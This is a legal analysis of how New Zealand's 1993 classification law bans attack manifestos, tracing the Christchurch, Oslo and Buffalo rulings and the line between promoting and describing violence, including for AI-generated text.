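# When text written by an AI model becomes a banned publication

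## How a classification regime bans a text

A classification regime is a legal system in which an official body examines individual works, such as films, books or computer files, and can restrict or ban them. New Zealand's current regime has operated since October 1994 under the *Films, Videos, and Publications Classification Act 1993*. It deals mostly with films, video games and images of child sexual abuse, but it also covers text alone. The censors have used it against attack manifestos, including the one that accompanied the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019.

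An attack manifesto is a text in which an attacker justifies the violence and usually urges others to repeat it. In *Countering Violent Extremism*, the Classification Office describes such texts as a trend, particularly among white supremacist killers. The man who killed ten people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022 cited the Christchurch manifesto as a direct influence. His account is weak evidence that the manifesto caused the attack, since he might have acted anyway, but it does explain why censors worry more that a manifesto will inspire another attack than that it will offend people.

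A language model is a program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and then writes new text in reply to a request, a word or part of a word at a time. Language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a form of what the free-expression think tank The Future of Free Speech (2025) calls generative AI, meaning systems that create text, images, audio, video or software code in response to what a user types. The same model can write a school essay on the Christchurch attacks and, if nothing stops it, a new manifesto praising them. New Zealand law treats those two texts very differently because of how the 1993 Act is worded.

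### What counts as a publication

In the 1993 Act, a publication is a thing that carries content, even if it has never been made public and nobody has seen it. The definition in section 2 covers films, books, sound recordings, pictures and newspapers, as well as "any print or writing" and any object with words or images on it. In 2005 Parliament added a paragraph covering anything that stores information a computer can reproduce as words, images or sounds, including computer files. Since 2022 the definition has also covered copies of a livestream, but not the livestreaming itself, which is a separate offence.

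The censors have used this breadth. The Classification Office's *What we classify* mentions jigsaws, bumper stickers, T-shirts, billboards and a drink can. An unsent draft on a laptop also counts as a publication, and the Office's guidance in *AI‑Generated Content* treats writing from AI tools the same as any other writing.

A classification applies to one work and to every copy "identical in content" with it, so an altered version needs its own decision.

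### The test of injury to the public good

New Zealand law calls a banned publication "objectionable". Under section 3(1) of the Act, a publication is objectionable if it deals with a subject such as sex, horror, crime, cruelty or violence in a way that makes its availability "likely to be injurious to the public good". War histories, crime novels and court reports all deal with violence, but they are not banned because the way they treat it is unlikely to injure the public good. A reader's disgust is not enough to meet the test.

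For some material Parliament did the weighing in advance. Section 3(2) makes a publication objectionable automatically if it "promotes or supports, or tends to promote or support" any of these:

- the sexual exploitation of children or young people
- the use of violence or coercion to make someone take part in sexual conduct
- sexual conduct with a dead body
- the use of urine or excrement in degrading or sexual conduct
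- bestiality
- torture, or the infliction of extreme violence or extreme cruelty

To promote an act is to advance or encourage it, as opposed to describing or depicting it. *Banned or illegal content*, from the Classification Office, explains the word slightly more broadly, to include content that "normalises" harmful or criminal behaviour. In *Society for the Promotion of Community Standards Inc* (2005), the Court of Appeal read "tends to" as "likely", meaning a real, material or substantial risk. A remote chance that a text will encourage some reader does not meet that standard.

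Terrorism is not on the automatic list in section 3(2). A manifesto can still fall under that section, because a call for massacre may well promote extreme violence or extreme cruelty, but the censor has to find that it does. The Office's public guidance includes terrorist content among the material that is "always classified as objectionable" when it promotes or supports the behaviour in question. Most cases may end that way, but the guidance describes the statute poorly, because the statute leaves the promotion of terrorism for the censor to weigh.

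The censor weighs every publication outside the automatic list under sections 3(3) and 3(4). Section 3(3) requires the censor to give "particular weight" to the extent, degree and manner in which a publication does certain things, several of which could apply to a manifesto. A manifesto may deal with the infliction of serious physical harm, degrade or dehumanise people, or promote or encourage "criminal acts or acts of terrorism". It may also represent a group as inherently inferior because of a characteristic, such as race or religion, on which the Human Rights Act 1993 forbids discrimination. None of these is decisive by itself, and the censor will give less weight to a page of such material in a long novel than to a pamphlet made of nothing else.

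Section 3(4) then adds six further considerations:

- the dominant effect of the publication as a whole
- the impact of the medium
- its character, including any literary, artistic, social, cultural, educational or scientific merit
- the people who are its intended or likely audience
- the purpose for which someone means it to be used
- any other relevant circumstances of its intended or likely use

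A censor can judge a work's dominant effect, medium and merit largely from the work itself. Its audience, purpose and use are facts about people, so the censor must infer them from the text or find evidence elsewhere. The six considerations do not apply to the automatic list, so on the wording of the Act, a work that promotes extreme cruelty is banned even if it is well written.

Section 4 makes classification a matter of "expert judgment". The censor must consider any available evidence on the points listed above, but does not need such evidence to reach a decision. The Office can therefore ban a text without proof that it has moved anyone to violence. This gives officials wide discretion, and much of the procedure makes sense as a check on it.

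### Who decides, and who can overturn the decision

The Classification Office legally consists of two people, the Chief Censor and the Deputy Chief Censor. The Governor-General appoints each for up to three years on the advice of the Minister of Internal Affairs, who needs the agreement of two other ministers. The Office must nonetheless make its decisions independently of government. The Office's *Briefing to the Incoming Minister* (2023) lists 24 staff and 649 commercial publications classified in 2022/23, along with 231 submissions from enforcement agencies and the courts. Most of those submissions were child sexual abuse material, followed by terrorist and violent extremist content.

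The police, the customs service and the Department of Internal Affairs submit material from their investigations to the Office, and anyone else can submit a work with the Chief Censor's permission. Under section 13(3) of the Act, the Chief Censor can also decide that the Office should examine a work no one has submitted. The Chief Censor then directs the head of customs or of Internal Affairs in writing to take all reasonable steps to obtain a copy and submit it.

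The examination is mostly done in writing, and nobody has a right to a hearing. The Chief Censor decides whom to notify, starting with any known owner, maker, distributor or publisher who has an interest in the work, and these people can make written submissions. The Office can also consult outside experts. It then classifies the work as unrestricted, as objectionable, or as objectionable except for certain purposes or certain people, such as adults or a named class of researchers. It gives written reasons and enters the decision in a public register.

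Files can spread online faster than this procedure works, so Parliament added a faster one, in force since February 2022. If the Chief Censor believes the public urgently needs to be warned, the Office can make an interim assessment using whatever information is readily available. The law then treats the publication as objectionable for up to 20 working days while the Office completes the full examination. According to the Office's briefing, it had used this power three times by November 2023, including once within hours of the Buffalo attack. Inspectors can also order websites, including foreign ones that serve New Zealanders, to take a publication down. They need only reasonable grounds to believe that it is objectionable, and a host that refuses risks a penalty of up to NZ$200,000.

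People who disagree with a classification can ask the Classification Review Board, a separate nine-member body, to review it. The Board was called the Film and Literature Board of Review until the *Regulatory Systems (Internal Affairs) Amendment Act 2026* took effect in June 2026. The person who submitted the work, or its owner, maker, publisher or distributor, can apply. Anyone else needs permission from the head of Internal Affairs, who must grant it unless a review would be against the public interest. Applicants generally have 30 working days to apply after the classification is entered in the register. The Board examines the work "without regard to the decision of the Classification Office", and its classification replaces the earlier one.

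A party dissatisfied with the Board's decision can appeal to the High Court, and from there to the Court of Appeal, but only on questions of law. The judges rule on whether the Board understood its statute, and do not read the work and form their own view of the public good. *Living Word Distributors v Human Rights Action Group* reached the Court of Appeal, which decided it in August 2000. The judges began by observing that an appellant must first identify the passages in the High Court's judgment that it claims are wrong.

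Three years after a decision to ban a text, its owner, maker or publisher can ask the Office to reconsider, and anyone else can ask with the Chief Censor's permission. A defendant in a criminal case can force a reconsideration after one year.

### Offences and penalties

Under the Act, it is an offence to make, supply, distribute or possess an objectionable publication. The maximum penalties depend on what the person knew.

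| Conduct | No knowledge that the work is objectionable | Knowledge, or reasonable cause to believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Making, supplying or distributing | Fine of NZ$10,000 (company: NZ$30,000) | 14 years in prison (company: fine of NZ$200,000) |
| Possessing | Fine of NZ$2,000 (company: NZ$5,000) | 10 years in prison or a fine of NZ$50,000 (company: fine of NZ$100,000) |

The middle column describes strict liability, under which not knowing that the work was objectionable is no defence. The rule is somewhat less strict for distribution, because a person distributes a work only if they intend or know of the act and know in general terms what the work is or contains. A courier or network operator that only carries the material does not count as distributing it. The rule is harsher for possession, and a person can possess an electronic file without having deliberately saved it. *An Objectionable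 Offence*, a legal paper on the possession offence, records that critics attacked this use of strict liability while the bill was before Parliament, and ends by calling for reform.

Making an objectionable text is a crime even if its author shows it to nobody. A person can also commit these offences with a text that the Office has never classified. If the question of whether such a text is objectionable comes up in court, the judge must send the question to the Office, unless the defendant admits that it is.

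The Act protects officials who handle such material as part of their duties, and people who hold it in good faith for legal proceedings or to hand it to someone entitled to have it. None of these defences is specific to journalists or scholars, but they can apply to the Office for an exemption.

### What the Bill of Rights changes

Penalties on this scale are in tension with free speech, which New Zealand protects through the *New Zealand Bill of Rights Act 1990*. In *The role of this companion paper*, the Royal Commission of Inquiry into the Christchurch attacks quotes the two central provisions. Section 14 gives everyone freedom of expression, including the freedom to seek, receive and share information and opinions of any kind in any form. Section 5 allows only reasonable limits on that freedom, prescribed by law, that the state can demonstrably justify in a free and democratic society.

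The protection is weaker than an American reader might expect. Community Law's *Limitations on the government* explains that the Bill of Rights is not supreme law and that other statutes stay valid even where they breach it, so no court can strike down the 1993 Act. The Bill of Rights still binds any body that performs a public function, including the Office and the Board. A summary from the Courts of New Zealand adds that a statute is to be read consistently with the protected rights where its wording allows.

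That rule matters most for the vaguest words in the 1993 Act, such as "promotes", "supports" and "injurious". In the *Moonen* case, the Board had banned a book and some photographs under the automatic list, and the High Court saw no legal error. The Court of Appeal disagreed. In the passage that the lawyer Tony Ellis reproduces in *Moonen 4*, the judges held that section 3(2) had been interpreted and applied to these works without considering the Bill of Rights. So even under the automatic list, a censor must first decide whether a work promotes the act in question, taking freedom of expression into account. The Office describes the resulting threshold as "very high".

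### A finished text and a request

Every step of this procedure starts from an existing text. In its briefing, the Office calls the Act a product of an "analogue" era, designed for discrete pieces of content such as a film on DVD. In a June 2026 article, Chief Censor Caroline Flora compares AI tools to a pen or a camera, in that the Office classifies what they produce rather than the tools themselves.

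Unlike a pen, a language model receives a request, and at that point there is no text yet whose dominant effect could be assessed. The user may have explained the purpose, truthfully or not, or may have typed a single line. The answer might stay in one student's notes or be on a forum within the hour. A censor has weeks, outside experts and a review board to correct mistakes, while a model replies in seconds and will probably word the next reply differently. The difficulty is how to use a test for finished texts to decide which requests a model can answer, which it should decline, and on what grounds.

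## Promoting violence and describing it: the Christchurch ruling

New Zealand's censors take their definition of promotion from two Court of Appeal judgments. *Moonen* concerned a book and photographs that the Board of Review had banned for promoting the sexual exploitation of children. *Living Word* concerned two American videos that opposed gay rights. In March 2019 the Classification Office applied both judgments to the Christchurch manifesto and published 13 pages of reasons.

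### Acts and opinions

One of the *Living Word* videos argued that gay people should not get "special rights", and the other presented homosexuality as a cause of the spread of AIDS. The Board banned both in 1997, mainly because it thought they portrayed gay people as inherently inferior. The High Court upheld the ban, though the judges admitted they were troubled by the limit on free expression. In *Living Word Distributors v Human Rights Action Group* (2000), the Court of Appeal quashed both decisions and told the Board to reconsider the videos.

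The appeal judges read the list in section 3(1), "sex, horror, crime, cruelty, or violence", as a limit on the censor's power. A work must deal with something of that kind before anyone can ask whether it injures the public good, and the list points to "activity rather than to the expression of opinion or attitude". Lawyers call this the subject matter gateway. Representing a group as inferior counts against a work that has passed the gateway, but it is not a separate reason for a ban. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, a censor could use public injury to ban discussion of any subject.

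One of the five judges, Justice Thomas, wrote separately and acknowledged that such videos can mislead the uninformed, wound gay people and turn others against them. Thomas still held that the videos were "essentially political tracts" and that the Act did not cover them, since the harm did not come from the way they dealt with sex or violence.

The judgment was controversial. Wilson's *Offensive Language and Serious Harm* (2017) describes how it narrowed the censors' powers and led to a review of the legislation. In 2005 Parliament responded by letting censors set age limits for highly offensive language and some other material. *Knowing Where to Draw the Line*, a University of Otago dissertation on art and censorship, adds that an official inquiry had recommended removing the gateway altogether, but Parliament kept it.

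The gateway protects a good deal of extreme writing. A pamphlet that demands an end to immigration expresses an opinion, and the censor cannot act against it, however ugly its tone, unless it also deals with violence or something similar. The gateway does not protect an attack manifesto, because a manifesto of that kind is about killing people. To judge one, the censor needs a way to distinguish promoting violence from describing it.

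### What turns description into promotion

The test for whether a publication promotes or supports a prohibited activity comes from *Moonen v Film and Literature Board of Review* (1999, reported in 2000). The Film and Literature Board of Review (2019) quotes the key paragraph in its decision on the Christchurch attacker's livestreamed video. The judges held that promotion and support are concerned with a publication's effect, "not with the purpose or the intent" of whoever made it or has it. That effect must be one that "advocates or encourages" the activity. Describing or depicting the activity is not necessarily enough; there must be "something about the way" the publication handles it that has the effect of promoting it.

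The Classification Office defines supporting an activity as upholding and strengthening it so that it is more likely to endure. Under that definition and the Court of Appeal's later reading of "tends to" as "likely", a text promotes violence if the way it treats the violence is likely to encourage it. Neither the writer's intent nor the presence of graphic detail settles whether a text meets this test.

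The distinction was hard to apply even to the works in *Moonen*. The case returned to the Court of Appeal of New Zealand in 2002, where the argument was about whether material describing an activity tended to promote it. The Board has since read the two judgments together as setting a high threshold.

The livestream decision shows how a work crosses that threshold. Brian Johnston, a Christchurch man, applied for a review of the Office's ban, arguing that people see worse on television news and that banning this video would mean banning violence across all media. The Film and Literature Board of Review agreed that depicting extreme cruelty was not "the end of the matter" and looked at what the attacker had added to the killings. He had played music linked to violence or to the white supremacist movement on the way to the mosque. His weapons carried slogans and the name of a man who had attacked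 a mosque in Quebec. Afterwards he laughed, called his victims targets and complained that he had not killed more. The Board concluded that the video celebrated the massacre, and it upheld the ban in June 2019. If a security camera had recorded the same deaths without those additions, a censor could still have restricted the footage for its cruelty, but would have had trouble calling it promotion.

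As a check, the Board's members also set aside everything they knew from the news and judged the video by its content alone, and they reached the same result. The Office did not do this with the manifesto, where it relied much more on context.

### Why the Office did not use the automatic ban

Chief Censor David Shanks called in the manifesto, a 74-page text file titled "The Great Replacement", within two days of the attack. The title comes from a French book whose author claims that non-white immigrants are replacing Europe's white majority. According to the Classification Office's *Notice of Decision Under Section 38(1)* (2019), dated 23 March, the manifesto contains a short introduction to this theory, a long interview the writer conducts with himself, messages to particular political and religious groups, and 43 pages of opinions and strategy. The Office asked nobody for submissions because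 it thought the public needed a quick decision.

The manifesto clearly passed through the gateway, since it justified murder and stated criminal intent. The Office then considered extreme violence or extreme cruelty, the relevant item on the automatic list in section 3(2), and decided not to rely on it.

The Office gave several reasons. The manifesto advocates murder as part of a political programme without specifying the kind or amount of violence, and it does not describe torture or cruelty in detail. The passages that justify killing children troubled the Office more, because killing a child deliberately is "inherently cruel", but it found them too closely tied to the wider promotion of terrorism to consider separately. Finally, much of the manifesto's persuasive force came from its association with the attack, which the Office could fully consider only under sections 3(3) and 3(4).

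The Office's reasoning for not using the automatic ban is not entirely convincing. A page later, it calls the references to child murder "repeated, unambiguous and highly promotional". If killing children is inherently cruel and the text promotes it, the automatic ban seems available, and *Moonen* does not require a work to dwell on the details. But the Office's choice had a clear advantage for free expression, because the Office then had to weigh the manifesto's merit, audience and purpose and explain its decision.

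### Eight tactics

Under section 3(3)(d), which covers crime and terrorism, the Classification Office found that the manifesto promoted both to a high degree. The Office listed eight tactics it considered common among terrorist groups.

| Tactic | What the Office found in the manifesto |
|---|---|
| Calling for terrorist violence | Repeated, unambiguous calls to act at once |
| Identifying targets | Information about places in New Zealand, two of which the attacker did not attack |
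| Supplying means and methods | Brief references to types of explosive and their use |
| Creating false urgency | A portrayal of non-white residents as an invasion already under way |
| Dehumanising people | The claim that these "invaders", children included, are a threat that readers must remove |
| Invoking a historic struggle | Religious history and old place names that make murder look like part of an ancient war |
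| Offering meaning through violence | Hints that a lost or unhappy reader could become a heroic leader |
| Building a community | Symbols, slogans and jokes that white supremacists recognise |

A direct call to kill clearly promotes violence. Targets and methods are information, so the Office explained why they also counted. It considered the risk from naming targets in light of "the promotional context of this document". The references to explosives were not very detailed, but a reader the manifesto had already persuaded might look for more.

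The remaining tactics are forms of persuasion, and all except dehumanisation appear in ordinary writing. Campaigners create urgency, national histories invoke ancient struggles, and fan clubs have in-jokes. In the manifesto, all of these tactics served the call to kill, so they were relevant to the extent and manner of the promotion. The Office did not rank the eight tactics or say how many would be enough for a ban. Anyone who decided bans by counting them would ban many political speeches.

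Some of the tactics were not specific to white supremacism. The Office compared the manifesto's use of history with that of *Dabiq*, an Islamic State magazine it had already banned, which also presents terrorism as part of a long religious war.

### Irony and in-jokes

Parts of the manifesto are jokes. The writer answers a question about violent entertainment with sarcasm about video games, and responds to an imaginary insult with a long, ridiculous threat that internet users had been copying and pasting for years. Before the attack, he asked people on a forum to spread his message by "shitposting", slang for flooding a discussion with provocative nonsense to derail it.

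The Classification Office thought these jokes had two audiences. Outsiders would waste time arguing about video games or taking the threat literally, while sympathetic readers would recognise the writer as "one of us" and so find the calls to violence more persuasive. The Office concluded that the text clearly promoted murder and terrorism, however much of it was a joke.

That reasoning fits *Moonen*, since a joke can encourage people just as a sermon can. It also fits the 2005 case on "tends to", which concerned a violent satirical film, *Visitor Q*. *Knowing Where to Draw the Line* recounts that the judges accepted that a work showing moral corruption with absurd exaggeration can still tend to promote it. So a writer cannot make a call to violence lawful by labelling it parody. But the Office did not treat irony as suspicious in itself. A parody that makes a terrorist look foolish to the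 people he wants to recruit would have the opposite effect from the manifesto, even if it borrowed some of his vocabulary.

### Racism without a claim of inferiority

The most surprising finding in the ruling concerns section 3(3)(e), which covers claims that a group is inherently inferior. Although the writer calls himself a racist, the Classification Office found that the manifesto "cannot be fairly said" to promote the idea that any ethnic group is inferior, and saw grudging admiration instead. The writer credits non-white people with larger families, stronger communities and greater religious devotion, and presents these strengths as the reason they are dangerous.

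This did not soften the Office's view of the manifesto. Portraying people as a powerful threat can make killing them look like self-defence, and the Office had already counted that against the text under section 3(3)(d). Oddly, although dehumanisation was one of the eight tactics it identified, the Office did not list section 3(3)(c), which covers works that dehumanise people, as a relevant provision. It seems to have cared about the dehumanising language mainly as a means of promoting violence.

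In its conclusion, the Office wrote that it was not banning the manifesto as "hate speech" or for its extreme political views, even though most New Zealanders would find it repugnant. It drew on the American scholar Susan Benesch's criteria for dangerous speech to separate offensive language from language likely to lead to violence. This applies the reasoning of *Living Word* to a much nastier text, whose encouragement to kill was unlawful though its opinions were not.

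### How much depended on the attack

The attack influenced almost every stage of the Classification Office's reasoning. It was one reason the Office did not use the automatic ban, because the link to the killings gave the manifesto "a high level of authority and persuasiveness" with its intended readers. It also dominated the discussion of the work's overall effect, where the Office stressed that the attacker had put the text online minutes before he began shooting and had distributed it alongside the livestream. In its conclusion, the Office also said that the link to the killings increases the text's power over vulnerable readers.

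The Office did not say whether it would have banned the manifesto if there had been no attack. It described the text in passing as lengthy, amateur and somewhat contradictory, but the calls to kill, the targets and the references to explosives could well have been enough for a ban. The Office's earlier bans on Islamic State magazines are only a partial guide, since readers of those magazines already knew that the publisher killed people.

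A manifesto generated by a language model is not linked to a massacre and has no famous killer as its author, so a censor would have a weaker case that it carries authority and would have to rely more on its words. The case would be stronger if someone circulated the text under an attacker's name, or carried out an attack and left the text behind as an explanation.

Under section 3(4) the Office also weighed points in the manifesto's favour. It accepted that the text could help researchers and reporters, but left them to apply for exemptions rather than creating a special classification for them. It thought the text much less useful to ordinary readers, because the writer was trying to mislead them. It also conceded that the manifesto would probably not persuade or harm most adults. It banned the text because a minority of readers, some of them young, might be persuaded or harmed, and even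 a few might act on it.

### The review

Members of the public could challenge the ruling. A list of exemptions released by the Classification Office (2022) shows that in April 2019 the Office let one group and its lawyers read the manifesto so they could have the ban reviewed, provided they kept the document secure and deleted it afterwards. The Film and Literature Board of Review confirmed that the manifesto was objectionable. The Department of Internal Affairs' *Film and Literature Board of Review Decisions* dates the decision to 12 August.

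In RNZ's *Accused shooter's manifesto 'crosses the line'* (2019), Shanks said the manifesto had "promoted, encouraged and justified acts of murder and terrorist violence". He also pointed to attacks since March on a synagogue in Poway, California, a Walmart in El Paso, Texas, and a mosque in Norway. Early reports suggested that the manifesto had inspired the attackers, whose own writings showed its influence. That is better evidence than the Office had in March, when it could only predict imitation. It still doesn't distinguish the influence of the text from that of the massacre, and since all three attacks took place abroad, they are weak evidence of whether a ban in New Zealand prevents anything.

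### Objections to the ban

The best-known objection is that a ban makes people want to read the text. Stephen Franks, a lawyer and spokesman for the Free Speech Coalition, a New Zealand campaign group, said he had no interest in the manifesto until it became "forbidden fruit", as reported in WHYY's *New Zealand mosque killings spark debate over free speech* (2019). Claus Blok Thomsen, a Danish journalist, covered the trial of the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik, when many newspapers avoided discussing Breivik's ideas. Some of the victims' families told Thomsen that this self-censorship turned Breivik into a martyr.

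In a public summary, *The Great Replacement classification decision* (2019), the Office accepted that a ban might increase the manifesto's appeal to some individuals, but held that its main duty was to keep such material out of easy reach of people who might be radicalised. It also counted notoriety as a reason for the ban, because each new copy gave the attacker some of the recognition he wanted and made him an example to others. Both effects are plausible, and the Office was guessing which is larger. Thomsen's point is about timid reporting, which the ban does not require. New Zealanders can still discuss the attacker's ideas in as much detail as they like, as long as they don't pass on the manifesto.

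The Coalition also objected on principle, arguing in *Banning of manifesto is a step too far* (2019) that New Zealand had survived worse threats by letting citizens "hear, read, and reject evil for themselves", and that the manifesto should be as available as *Mein Kampf*. Shanks answered in Newshub's *Christchurch terror attack manifesto crosses a line that Mein Kampf didn't* (2019) that Hitler's book reflected evil ideas that people needed to debate and understand, while the manifesto told readers to kill and gave them ideas about how to do it. He did not claim that it endangered ordinary adults, but it was aimed at people who were already susceptible, and a rule based on the average reader's good sense does not help much with them.

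David Cumin, another Coalition spokesman, had read the manifesto. He thought it was objectionable but that it fell short of "immediate incitement of violence". New Zealand law does not use that standard, though it may be a good one for a free speech law. Cumin made a stronger argument to Newshub, saying that there was only weak evidence that bans prevent copycat attacks, and that the attack itself inspires imitators more than any document does. Shanks admitted that anyone determined to find the manifesto would find it. The argument for the ban is therefore the fairly modest one that it makes the text harder to come across by accident and riskier to share.

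Civil libertarians were divided. Thomas Beagle, who chaired the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, called the ruling neither extreme nor novel, in remarks quoted by the blog The Standard. A writer on the news site Scoop objected from the left that an official call for "real care" in reporting on the manifesto would intimidate journalists. The call worries me less than a ban on reporting would, but people who are unsure where promotion begins may decide not to describe the text at all.

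The law is vague, which makes this more likely. Critics can reasonably ask what it means for a work to "tend to promote" something, and past decisions aren't reassuring. *Knowing Where to Draw the Line* describes a decision from 1999, a few months before *Moonen*, in which the Board looked for titillation, provocation or even a suggestion of "grooviness". In 1995 the Office had cleared two sadomasochistic photographs by Robert Mapplethorpe, reasoning that they supported his art and not the acts they showed.

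The law offers partial answers. The phrase "tends to" appears in section 3(2), which the Office did not use against the manifesto. Section 3(3)(d) requires that a work actually promote or encourage crime. The dissertation also notes that, under the 2005 judgment, a censor who finds a case marginal must favour freedom of expression. But the judges left the exact meaning of "likely" to the censors' expertise, and in this case the experts were the Office's own staff. In an exchange published as *Information around the decision to censor objectionable document* (2019), the Office told a member of the public that it had not needed outside opinion. The lack of outside opinion hardly matters for a text as explicit as the manifesto, but it would matter for one that only hints at violence, where the main safeguards are the written reasons and the right to a review.

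### An essay, a summary and a profile

A history essay on the Christchurch attacks might explain what the attacker believed, where he found his ideas and why they appeal to some people. A censor could examine it because it deals with violence, but explaining why an idea appeals to people is different from promoting it. The essay can also take a political side. In its reply to an *Official Information Act request* (2024), the Office wrote that nobody can ban a work "simply for discussing whether something should be legal or illegal". It also said that it considers each work as a whole, so a page setting out the attacker's reasoning does not make an entire essay objectionable. An essay that concluded he was right to kill would be much more likely to be banned, since the Office treated his justification of murder as part of what encouraged others to copy the attack. A scholarly tone and footnotes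 would be relevant to the essay's merit, but it would still be justifying murder.

The Office's own ruling is the best example to follow when writing a neutral summary. The ruling, which is public on the Office's website, goes through the manifesto part by part and quotes some of it. The Office attributes the claims to "the writer", corrects his history and explains his jokes. It mentions that he identified further targets in New Zealand and discussed explosives, but it doesn't name the targets or repeat what he said about explosives. A shorter summary can do the same, and it doesn't need to condemn him in every sentence. A summary becomes more like an abridged edition of the manifesto if it states the manifesto's claims as facts, without attribution, or gathers scattered remarks about targets into a convenient list.

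Calling something news does not settle the question either. In 2017 Australia's online safety regulator asked the country's Classification Board to classify a webpage and related content. News.com.au later reported that the decision had forced it to remove an article about Islamic State. In its *Response to the News.com.au article*, the Board denied that it had banned a news site from reporting a terror threat. Australia has its own statute, but the dispute shows that a journalist and a censor can disagree about whether the same page is reporting.

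The sympathetic profile is the hardest of these texts to judge. Newspapers often profile killers. Within days of the Christchurch attack, the news site Stuff published 1,800 words on the attacker without naming him, according to WHYY. In WHYY's own report, gym-goers and a rifle club official remember him as polite and helpful. A writer can go further and make readers feel sorry for him by describing a lonely childhood, but evoking pity for a murderer is not the same as supporting his crime or encouraging readers to commit one.

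A profile begins to promote violence when it presents the killing as admirable, as when a lonely man finds his purpose, acts while others only talk, and earns a place in history. The Office found the same promise of meaning through violence in the manifesto. Under *Moonen*, it makes no difference that the writer only wanted to humanise the killer. Reasonable censors would disagree about many profiles that fall between pity and admiration, and in those cases the law favours letting people read them.

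## Extracts, copied passages and research access: the Oslo and Buffalo rulings

Anyone who writes about a manifesto will probably need to repeat some of it. The 1993 Act does not set a number of words that a writer can safely copy, so writers have to infer the limits from how the Classification Office treats parts of banned works. Its rulings on the Oslo manifesto in 2021 and the Buffalo manifesto in 2022 are useful because both killers took much of their material from other people.

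### A ban ten years after the attack

On 22 July 2011 Anders Breivik, a far-right Norwegian, killed 77 people with a bomb in Oslo and a mass shooting at a summer camp. The same day he emailed about 1,000 contacts a manifesto titled "2083: A European Declaration of Independence". New Zealand's Classification Office took no action on it for nearly a decade, partly to avoid drawing attention to it and partly because it had no significant link to the country. Then the Royal Commission on the Christchurch attacks described how much the manifesto had influenced the attacker, who followed much of its practical advice. Chief Censor David Shanks called in the text on 28 April 2021 and announced the ban in December.

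In its ruling, the Office described a "classification paradox". If it announces a ban, it advertises the text, but if it bans the text quietly, people may commit a crime by keeping a file they believe is legal. It had handled this problem case by case, quickly banning the material from a 2019 attack in Halle, Germany, and leaving other texts alone because few New Zealanders had heard of them. A text may therefore be missing from the register only because the censors didn't want to publicise it. A language model that checked requests against a list of banned titles would miss such texts.

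The Office had sought no outside opinion on the Christchurch manifesto. This time it held workshops with Muslims, Jews and Christians, academics, people from the technology sector, young people and a survivor of the Oslo attacks. Some wanted the text to stay public so that people could debate and discredit it, and some feared that a ban would raise its status. Others wanted a ban with exemptions for research. Few participants supported an age limit, since most people likely to act on the manifesto are adults.

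The workshops also raised a question of fairness, because people seem more willing to defend free speech for far-right propaganda than for Islamist propaganda. The Office had banned the Islamist magazines *Dabiq* and *Inspire* years earlier. In the Classification Office's *White supremacist 'manifesto' banned* (2021), Shanks said that Breivik's text posed similar risks to the terrorist documents already banned.

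### Borrowed essays and a manual

Breivik's manifesto is a very long compilation in three books. The first two, about half of the text, use the work of anti-Islamic writers he admired to argue that Muslims are taking over Europe. The third sets out his plan for a violent revolution. It contains tactical and practical advice, a diary, an interview with himself and flattering photographs. He left some chapters unfinished and hoped that others would add to them.

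An essay that attacks Islam without urging violence is the kind of opinion that *Living Word* protects. But the Classification Office judged the borrowed writing by how Breivik had used it. It found that the first half of the compilation justified the Oslo attacks and the third book helped readers carry out more attacks, which took the whole well beyond "hateful, but protected political speech". The ban covers only the compilation, so it does not apply to an essay on the website where Breivik found it. That seems right, since otherwise a murderer could make a columnist's work illegal by copying it into a manifesto.

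The Office gave little weight to the manifesto's length. It accepted that most people would never finish the text, but thought that those who did would feel invested in its message. A reader could also skip straight to the instructions. Breivik had opened the third book with a long disclaimer, which he said would let readers distribute the text without fear of prosecution, but this made no difference either. A statement at the start of a request to a model that the manual is "for educational purposes only" deserves about as little weight if the manual would be just as usable.

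### The Buffalo manifesto

The Buffalo attack took place early on 15 May 2022, New Zealand time. Meeting notes in the Classification Office's *Publications from the 2022 Buffalo, New York mass shooting* show that staff met by video call at 11.20 that morning, about five hours later. Nobody could have properly examined all 180 pages of the manifesto by then. Rupert Ablett-Hampson, the acting Chief Censor, decided to issue an interim ban based on the parts he had seen and what his staff told him. The formal notice followed on 17 May and the final decision on 13 June.

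Ablett-Hampson was more careful than those times suggest. He called in a to-do list that the attacker had posted online but did not ban it immediately, and he waited until the next day to act on the livestream because he had not yet seen enough of it. The manifesto was easier to judge quickly because it named the Christchurch attacker as a motivation and repeated his replacement theory.

The Office had banned the Christchurch and Oslo manifestos for encouraging crime and terrorism, after weighing their merit, audience and purpose. In its final ruling, it instead banned the Buffalo manifesto under the automatic list in section 3(2), as a text that promotes extreme violence. The Office reasoned that the manifesto contained instructions for committing murder, gave readers a racist motive for it and came out with the livestream. More than 100 of its pages cover planning, weapons and equipment.

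This is hard to reconcile with the Oslo ruling. Breivik's manifesto also contains extensive instructions, yet the Office had not used the automatic list for it, because the text did not describe violence in detail. In both earlier rulings, the Office had also said that it could not fully consider a text's context under the automatic list, but in the Buffalo ruling it took the livestream into account. It added that it would have banned the Buffalo text under the ordinary test anyway. The choice between the list and the test would matter more for a work of real literary or scholarly merit.

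### How much the attacker copied

Estimates of the copying vary, mainly because researchers measured different parts of the text. The Anti-Defamation League, an American organisation that monitors antisemitism and extremism, found in *Striking Similarities Between Gendron and Tarrant Manifestos* that 23% of the Buffalo manifesto matched the Christchurch manifesto word for word. The matching passages, about 11,000 words in total, made up 63% of the Christchurch manifesto, which is much shorter.

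Peterka-Benton and Benton (2023), two academics at Montclair State University in New Jersey, searched more widely in *Online Radicalization Case Study of a Mass Shooting*, using the plagiarism detector Turnitin. They left out the pages on weapons and equipment because they wanted to know where the attacker had found his reasons for killing. According to a summary by Montclair State University (2023), he had copied at least 82% of the sections that gave those reasons. More than 56% came from other white nationalist attackers' manifestos and another 26% from white supremacist websites.

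The Daily Beast reported lower figures from the Khalifa Ihler Institute, a human rights group, which estimated that he copied about 28% of the whole document and 57% of the sections on motive. By contrast, *The Buffalo Attack*, an analysis from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes the "large majority" of the 180 pages as copied from the Christchurch manifesto. That can't be right if the ADL's word counts are correct, because the Christchurch text has about 17,000 words and the Buffalo text about 47,000. Even a complete copy would make up little more than a third of the Buffalo text.

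The ADL found the same questions in the same order in the two self-interviews, but the attacker had changed the target from Muslims to Black people and immigrants and added a section attacking Jews. The copying does not prove that his sources radicalised him. Peterka-Benton and Benton warn that he may have put the document together haphazardly from whatever was easy to find.

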